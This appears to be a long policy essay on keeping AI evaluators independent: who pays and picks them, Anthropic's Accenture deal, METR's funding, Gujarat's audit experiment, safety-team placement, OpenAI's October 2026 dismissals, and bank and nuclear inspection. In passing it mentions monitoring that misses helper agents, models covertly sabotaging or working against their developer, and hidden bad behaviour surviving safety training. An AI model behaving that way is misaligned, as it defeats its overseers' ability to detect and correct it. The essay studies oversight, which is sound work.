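Suppose Northfield pays its outside evaluator, and renewing her contract would be worth $2 million to her organisation. She thinks that if her report is mild, there is a 10% chance Northfield will drop her anyway, since companies change suppliers for many reasons. If she reports plainly that the monitoring misses helper agents, she thinks the chance rises to 40%. By her estimates, the extra 30% chance of losing $2 million means that candour costs her organisation $600,000 on average. She faces this pressure as long as she thinks Northfield might punish her, even if it never threatens or intends to.

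If a common fund pays the $2 million but Northfield still picks the evaluator, her position is the same, because she still loses the money if Northfield picks somebody else. But if a third party chooses the evaluator at random, annoying Northfield doesn't affect her chances, so she loses nothing by being candid, even if Northfield pays the fee.

She could also live on donations and charge Northfield nothing. She would keep most of her grants if Northfield stopped inviting her, but she might lose $500,000 from donors who support her because she has access.

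| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | What she loses if she isn't picked again | Expected cost of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | Northfield | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Common fund | Northfield | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Donors | Northfield | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Northfield, at a fixed fee | Third party, by lot | $2 million | Nothing |
| Common fund | Third party, by lot | $2 million | Nothing |

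The example leaves out her other clients. They might value a reputation for honesty, or avoid an evaluator who has embarrassed a developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the second possibility when he told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic chose the arrangement in the first row of the table for its first embedded evaluator. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, it announced that the consulting company Accenture would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

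Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because, it said, the work is important and urgent. It also said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic had proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

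Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

The evaluation fee may be a smaller conflict of interest than Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, which the announcement does not say, the $200 million a year would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could lose the contract without much harm, although the loss might matter more to the managers at Faculty, a far smaller business. But Accenture has also trained thousands of consultants to sell services built on Claude,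 and a report that Claude is unsafe could put off their customers. Accenture would have this reason to avoid an unfavourable finding even if a government paid for the evaluation.

On the day of the announcement, the evaluators' industry group, AI Evaluator Forum, published an open letter objecting to this kind of tie. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or have "other significant commercial business with them", and evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Besides Hinton, the signatories included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. All signed in a personal capacity.

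Accenture plainly fails the letter's condition about other business. Anthropic's payment does not in itself breach the letter, under which a developer may pay an evaluator as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. But the signatories also ask for funding that evaluators can count on after they reach unflattering conclusions, and a contract that Anthropic can decline to renew doesn't obviously provide that. Some signatories work for organisations that compete with Accenture for this work, so the condition about other business suits them. It is still reasonable, and financial auditors have faced restrictions on selling other services to their clients since 2002.

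Neither company appears to have answered this objection directly. In its announcement, Anthropic treats Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification, because a firm that installs AI for businesses and governments knows how they use it. That is a good reason to have Accenture test safeguards against misuse in an office, but a weaker reason to have it judge whether a model is secretly working against its developer. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic also said that the arrangement was not exclusive, and that it planned to bring in other evaluators while Accenture would do similar work for other developers. Several evaluators are better than one, since a second can contradict a first that was too lenient.

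A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out its criteria for evaluators, one of which is that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but a company can have a strong interest in a partner's success without depending on it.

### Evaluators who take no fee

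METR accepted no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, CNBC reports, and tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for risk assessments, investigations of incidents and other research, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. With this funding and fewer than 50 full-time staff, METR could probably survive a quarrel with any one developer.

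An evaluator that charges no fee may still receive valuable support from a developer. METR wrote some years ago, in a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that AI companies had given it non-public access and "compute credits", which pay for the use of their models. Testing an agent on long tasks can use a lot of computing power, so these credits can be valuable. If Northfield gave its evaluator $300,000 of credits and then withdrew them, she would have to find $300,000 elsewhere or run fewer tests.

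A donor could replace those credits but couldn't give her access to a model that Northfield hasn't released, and METR's experience suggests that access matters more. METR and Redwood refused payment for the Hugging Face report but still worried about future invitations as they wrote it.

Donors have their own interests. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among the critics who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. These claims can both be true, because an investor in Anthropic need not be an AI company or an executive of one, but may still own shares that would lose value after a damaging report.

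Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, for letting evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could easily fix this by asking every large donor about its stakes and publishing the answers, or by turning down donors who won't say.

Donors' beliefs could bias evaluators in the opposite direction. Someone who gives millions to study whether AI might cause a catastrophe probably thinks it might, and could lose interest in an evaluator who keeps reporting that the risk is low. METR's record doesn't fit either suspicion very well, since METR has agreed with Anthropic's low estimates of risk and also publicly criticised the company's reporting.

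Suspicion may still do damage, even if it is unfair. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, expects opponents of regulation to point to funding links between evaluators and the people who lobby for mandatory evaluations. He suggests that evaluators become more like ordinary businesses, less attached to a cause, and that government institutes or civil society groups hire them. This makes sense as long as those organizations do hire them, because a business with no cause and only AI developers as customers would be in the situation described in the first row of the table.

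### Jobs, shares and takeovers

Individual evaluators have financial interests too. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, writes that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's pace of development in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The relevant question on the AEF-1 checklist covers only evaluators who work for the developer at the same time, so METR could still correctly answer "no". Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks though no question required it, but the checklist should cover job offers, recent employers and past consulting. Evaluators who start talking to a developer about a job should also leave the team assessing that developer.

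Sometimes the developer wants to buy the whole organisation. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire before Goodfire turned it down, according to the news site The Information, as cited by Mowshowitz. If a harsh report made a $5 billion sale one percentage point less likely, it would cost the owners $50 million on average, or 25 times the value of the contract renewal in the Northfield example. Goodfire's refusal is reassuring, but OpenAI or another developer could make a new offer.

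Goodfire also has a link with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small shareholding might not matter. A large one could bias an evaluator by giving it a reason to be too hard on OpenAI.

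### Gujarat's pollution audits

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state government has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

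Their sample had 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants, covering about a fifth of the auditors' readings, and measured the same pollutants again.
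- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors were inventing numbers to let plants pass.

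Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement can't just be due to the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. An accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk of penalties, because the regulator could order a plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

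### How much of this applies to AI

The market for AI evaluation closely resembles Gujarat's old system, because the developer chooses the evaluator and can choose another next time. Most of the new American laws would leave that choice with the developer. The behaviour of auditing firms that worked under both Gujarat's old and new systems suggests that picking evaluators of good character is not enough.

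But the experiment does not show how much the change of payer mattered, because the researchers changed the method of assignment and the checks at the same time. A developer that only moved its evaluators' fees to a common fund could not cite the Gujarat experiment as support.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions the week after an audit and learn whether the auditor told the truth. When METR judges that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models is low, no comparable measurement can check that judgment. Waiting doesn't help much either. If the true risk were 1% a year, which most people would consider alarming, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe.

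Smaller claims are easier to check. Somebody else can repeat the Northfield evaluator's 100 runs and count the missing commands, reread 500 of the transcripts she classified as harmless, or give the model the tasks she says it failed. These checks would not settle whether her overall conclusion was right, but they would catch invented or careless results. They would also make it harder for her to soften the evidence, though she could still soften her interpretation of it. Repeating her tests would not reveal any she chose to skip, so whoever checks her work also needs to be free to run others.

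Random assignment would also need changes. One qualified auditor can measure a factory's emissions about as well as another, but SecureBio and Apollo have different expertise. If a lottery assigned SecureBio to look for covert sabotage, the evaluation would be independent but of little value. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator who upset one would have upset a large part of the market. Random assignment would protect her only if every developer had to accept the evaluator it was assigned.

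Gujarat's plants could not refuse an audit, and the regulator could shut them down. Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator might act on them. Anthropic and OpenAI let embedded evaluators in voluntarily, and making those evaluators more honest would not by itself give either company a reason to reduce a risk.

### Other ways to pay

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pool money in a common AI Assessment Fund. It argues that philanthropy has helped but is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A fund would let evaluators hire people for several years without first finding a client. It would have to choose the evaluators as well as pay them, or the expected cost of candour would stay at $600,000. If contributions were voluntary, the fund's managers would also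 risk losing money by offending a developer. With five equal contributors, one withdrawal would remove a fifth of the budget.

A levy that developers had to pay by law would remove that threat. It wouldn't need to be large, because a 0.1% levy on a single company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, not far short of METR's contributions for 2024. The main obstacle is getting the law passed.

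A levy can go wrong if the institutions that pay it can choose their regulator, as some US banks could. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was funded by compulsory fees from the institutions it supervised, but some of them could switch to a different regulator by changing their legal form. Washington Mutual, the largest institution it supervised, provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report on the financial crisis. The subcommittee found that the office had identified serious problems at the bank for years but had not forced it to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

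Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing alone would still let developers choose their evaluators, whereas assigning evaluators would remove that choice. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a 2025 paper from Oxford, recommends accrediting evaluators and having someone broker their relationships with AI companies, which is fairly close to assignment. A broker could keep a list of, say, four organisations qualified to assess biological risks and draw one whenever a developer needs that assessment.

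Assignment has run into political trouble before. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and after the financial crisis the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to some of the riskiest products. The final law of 2010 replaced the board with a study, and the regulator never set up the system. AI developers could object more strongly than bond issuers did, because an embedded evaluator sees trade secrets. Letting a developer reject one evaluator from each draw, with written reasons, would meet most of that objection.

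Spot checks by a second evaluator work by making dishonesty expensive. Suppose someone rechecks one in five of the Northfield evaluator's reports and has a 50% chance of noticing if a rechecked report has been softened, and that being caught would cost her $5 million in lost work. Softening a report then costs her $500,000 on average (20% of 50% of $5 million), less than the $600,000 she saves. Rechecking three in ten would raise the cost to $750,000 and make honesty the better choice. The checker needs the same access she had, though, and shouldn't depend on the same developer for its next job.

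Philanthropy can fund evaluations now, without a new law or an agreement among rival developers, and METR's work shows that it can fund good ones. It makes sense to keep using it while slower remedies develop, as long as donors publicly disclose their holdings. But the most valuable change would be to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic could do this without waiting for a levy or a fund, by continuing to pay, fixing the fee in advance, and asking CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute to draw the evaluator's name.

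## Where should an evaluation team sit, and to whom should it report?

A third party that drew the names of outside evaluators would still have no say over the evaluators a developer employs. The developer's managers set those employees' tasks and pay, and can usually move them to other work without giving a reason. An evaluator's place in the company also affects how soon she hears about a problem and whom she can tell.

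Suppose Northfield is deciding where to put its evaluator. She could join the research group that runs the agents, a separate safety group, or an internal audit department that answers to the board. She could also stay employed by an outside organization and work at Northfield's office.

| Placement | What she hears early | Who can reassign or dismiss her | Whom she can alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research or product group | Almost everything, including half-formed plans | The manager whose work she assesses | That manager, or the company's reporting channel for staff |
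| Separate safety group | Plans that come to the group for review, and whatever friends in research mention | The head of safety or the chief executive | The head of safety, the chief executive and perhaps a board committee |
| Internal audit | Little until an audit begins | The head of audit, whom only the board can remove | The board's audit committee |
| Outside employer, desk on site | Whatever the agreement covers and staff choose to tell her | Her employer, though Northfield can end her access | Her employer, and the public as far as the agreement allows |

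If she worked in the research group, she would probably have learned about the helper agents at the meeting where they were first proposed, weeks before any of them ran. But the manager who writes her performance review would also have promised results by the end of the quarter. In the safety group, she might hear about them over lunch or when a researcher filled in a form. As an internal auditor, she would have the best protection of the three positions, but she might not find out until the following spring, after the helpers had run unmonitored for months.

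### Three lines

Large companies often put checks on risk in several places at once. The usual scheme is the "three lines of defence", which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, popularised in 2013 and revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run the work, who are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who set rules, monitor the work and challenge the people doing it. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. The board also approves the appointment and removal of the head of audit.

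At Northfield, the researchers would have to make sure their agents' commands reach the log. The safety group would test whether they do. The auditors would ask whether the safety group's tests could have found the gap, and whether anyone acted on the results.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described how AI companies could adopt this scheme. He argued that it would reveal risks that nobody was covering and help the board to oversee management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that a board that hears about risk only from executives may get too favourable a picture. Internal auditors could correct it and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that this might not be enough, but he thought developers should at least follow practices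 that other industries already have. Under the later EU code of practice, signatories should make somebody, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate.

Banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, and many of them failed anyway. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI developer could easily have the same problem. An auditor who doesn't understand reinforcement learning will check that the safety group filed its reports, but won't notice that a test could never have found anything. Good internal auditors for AI would need much the same skills as METR's staff, and few people have them.

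### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is a good example of the second line. Evan Hubinger, who leads it, announced the team in January 2024 and described its mandate as red-teaming Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations. The team wrote the internal review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report that METR read in draft. According to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the team also gave feedback on the Frontier Red Team's report on the model's capabilities before the company classified and released the model.

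The team challenges other people's work and leaves decisions to executives. It also does research, including work on models with hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training. Its members therefore understand the methods they review, but they may also know the people who use those methods well.

Anthropic does not appear to have published who Hubinger's manager is, who could remove him, or whether he can go to the board without that manager's agreement. So outsiders can tell that the team is allowed to disagree, but not what would happen if it disagreed about something expensive.

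Letting METR read the internal review helps because METR could notice if managers pressed the team to soften its criticism after METR had seen a draft. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence it relied on. Every outside reviewer should ask this, because they would otherwise miss an objection that never got into the internal review.

### What companies do with their safety teams

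Technology companies have often moved or broken up teams of this kind.

| Date | Team | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Microsoft laid off the remaining members | It had added responsible-AI staff in its product teams and a central office |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most members moved to the generative AI group | They would be closer to the development of products |
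| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved the team after both its leaders left | It was integrating the work more deeply across its research |
| July 2024 | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to research on reasoning | He would keep working on safety in the new job |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Members joined other teams after their head, Miles Brundage, left | OpenAI supported his choice to do policy research outside the industry |

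In 2026 there was also the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team.

Several of these explanations make the argument for the first row of the earlier table, that safety staff who work beside the people building a model hear about problems earlier and can fix them faster. The explanations may well be sincere, and they could be right. But Jan Leike, one of the two departing leaders of Superalignment, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. No company has published evidence showing whether its models became safer or less safe after a reorganisation.

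In any case, these companies lost a separate safety group whose head could tell the chief executive that a whole project was a mistake. Safety researchers spread across product teams can improve individual products, but each reports to a manager who wants to ship. A developer that disperses its safety staff could keep some of the group's independence by leaving one senior person in charge of their pay and promotion.

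### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak worked on the safety team and the other two on alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

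OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. In a 9 October note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The leaders denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

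The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

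Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had been working on an agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

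Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

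All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. They also say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI has not published what information they mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke.

OpenAI dismissed the three employees after an investigation. Some of them had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and contact with outside evaluators was part of Korbak's job. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any of them passed on a secret, and the three have not shown that they were dismissed for their opinions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a post of 11 September in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The post somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism,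 though OpenAI dismissed him less than three weeks later.

Both accounts could be partly true. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for such investigations while this one was under way, and someone doing a new kind of job can break a rule in good faith when the rules are unfinished. METR's access had also caused friction. Korbak thought METR would not get enough, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

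Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may have made evaluators' work harder. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is an interested party and his account is second-hand, but some employees have probably become more careful. The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from outside evaluation. That did not happen, though the November agreements restricted which employees Apollo could talk to.

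OpenAI had faced a similar case in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had also held against him a memo he sent to board members about poor security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

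Two rules would make such disputes easier to settle. Before an outside evaluation starts, the company could write down which staff may speak to the evaluators, through which channels and about what. It could also require a board committee to approve the dismissal of any employee who works with the evaluators. The committee could examine the phone records and the alleged secret in private, so the company would not have to choose between exposing confidential information and asking everyone to trust it. Boards already have this kind of power over heads of internal audit.

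### Bank examiners

An evaluator with an outside employer doesn't have to worry that Northfield will sack her. But she may still come to see things the way Northfield does, because she spends every day with its staff. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have had serious trouble with this.

Government examiners work full-time on the largest US banks, often inside them. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and law dean at the University of Wyoming, pointed out that these examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force changes in its management. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of a CNBC report, also reports her view that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if a company picks them, restricts them and can ignore them.

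Even with these powers, examiners deferred to the banks they supervised. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners as too deferential to banks and afraid to contradict their own superiors. One person he interviewed said they had seen colleagues start to take the bank's side within three weeks.

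In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She said she was dismissed for refusing to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said the reason was her performance, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her finding was right. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. Journalists published parts of the recordings in September 2014, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on excessive deference two months later. Segarra worked for the regulator rather than the bank, but that did not protect her. Her own managers could be too close to the bank, just as METR's managers could be too close to Anthropic.

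In the mid-2010s the New York Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, moved many examiners out of the banks' buildings and into the regulators' own offices. The Comptroller's office also changed how long examiners stayed at a bank by making their rotation more formal. An examiner who visits twice a week makes fewer friends at the bank, but she also hears fewer remarks like the one that led to Northfield's gap.

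### Nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations inspectors permanently at US nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each. Their access is close to what Amodei promised. Federal rules require operators to give inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and a free office for their exclusive use. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC employs the inspectors, an operator can't send them away, and they normally can't stay at one plant for more than seven years.

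The programme has also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors were based at the plant. An NRC task force blamed the operator, but also found that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Being on site gave the inspectors a chance to notice the problem, but someone still had to recognise what the acid deposits meant.

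Like these inspectors, METR's team at Anthropic has a separate employer and wide access. But Anthropic can end the arrangement, and Clubic reports that the company itself calls the parallel with bank supervision imperfect. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff know they can be thrown out and some are too close to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

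Anthropic's control over METR's access is a weakness, and a desk in a shared building is an avoidable one, but METR can still be a meaningful check. Neither friendship nor the fear of losing access stopped METR from saying publicly, in its November review, that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR and Apollo could also exclude staff who have close friends or recent housemates at the company, though in a field this small they would sometimes have no eligible evaluators left.

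### Six people and a company of thousands

Gyges also objects that METR is far too small, as Jacob Krell did about the team of six at Anthropic. Krell's comparison with banks is weaker than it looks. In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 examiners from two regulators worked inside JPMorgan Chase, which had roughly 260,000 employees. That is one examiner for about every 2,400 employees, whereas Anthropic would have one evaluator for about every 830 if it has 5,000 employees.

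JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion that year through trades by its chief investment office, where none of the 110 examiners was stationed. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office and planned examinations of it, but had not carried them out. More examiners might have helped, but the New York Fed should also have stationed some of the ones it had in that office.

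A team of six can do useful work if it doesn't try to follow everything. If meetings, documents and incidents take up 60% of its time, the equivalent of 2.4 people is left for investigations. METR used about that many for its eleven-week study of Anthropic's pace, so the team could complete roughly four such studies a year. Anthropic could make dozens of important decisions in that time, and the team could look only briefly at most of them.

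Rotation makes this harder. If a new evaluator needs three months to learn how the company works, that takes up a quarter of a one-year tour but only about 8% of a three-year tour. The New York Fed's experience at JPMorgan suggests that the loss can be worse than that. The inspector general found that the supervisory team lost much of its knowledge of the chief investment office in a 2011 reorganisation, the year before the office's losses. Technical knowledge of an AI company goes out of date within months anyway, but it takes longer to replace an evaluator's knowledge of which engineer will answer a blunt question, or which of last year's promises the company has quietly dropped.

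Nuclear inspectors may spend up to seven years at a plant, which seems too long for evaluators at an AI company, where they and the staff already share friends and former employers. Tours of two or three years would make more sense, with two members of a six-person team leaving each year after a month's overlap with their replacements. METR would struggle to do even this at several companies, since teams of six at Anthropic and OpenAI would take up about a quarter of its staff.

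Developers also recruit from evaluators, another kind of rotation. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Such hires bring expertise that developers badly need. To limit the conflict of interest, evaluators' contracts could copy the US law that makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined.

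A developer would do best to keep its own evaluators in a separate safety group that is close enough to the researchers to hear about helper agents before they run. Removing the group's head should require the board's consent, and an internal auditor can check whether management acts on the group's findings. The outside team should meet regularly with the same board committee, without managers present. At JPMorgan, somebody could have used such a meeting to ask why nobody had examined the chief investment office.
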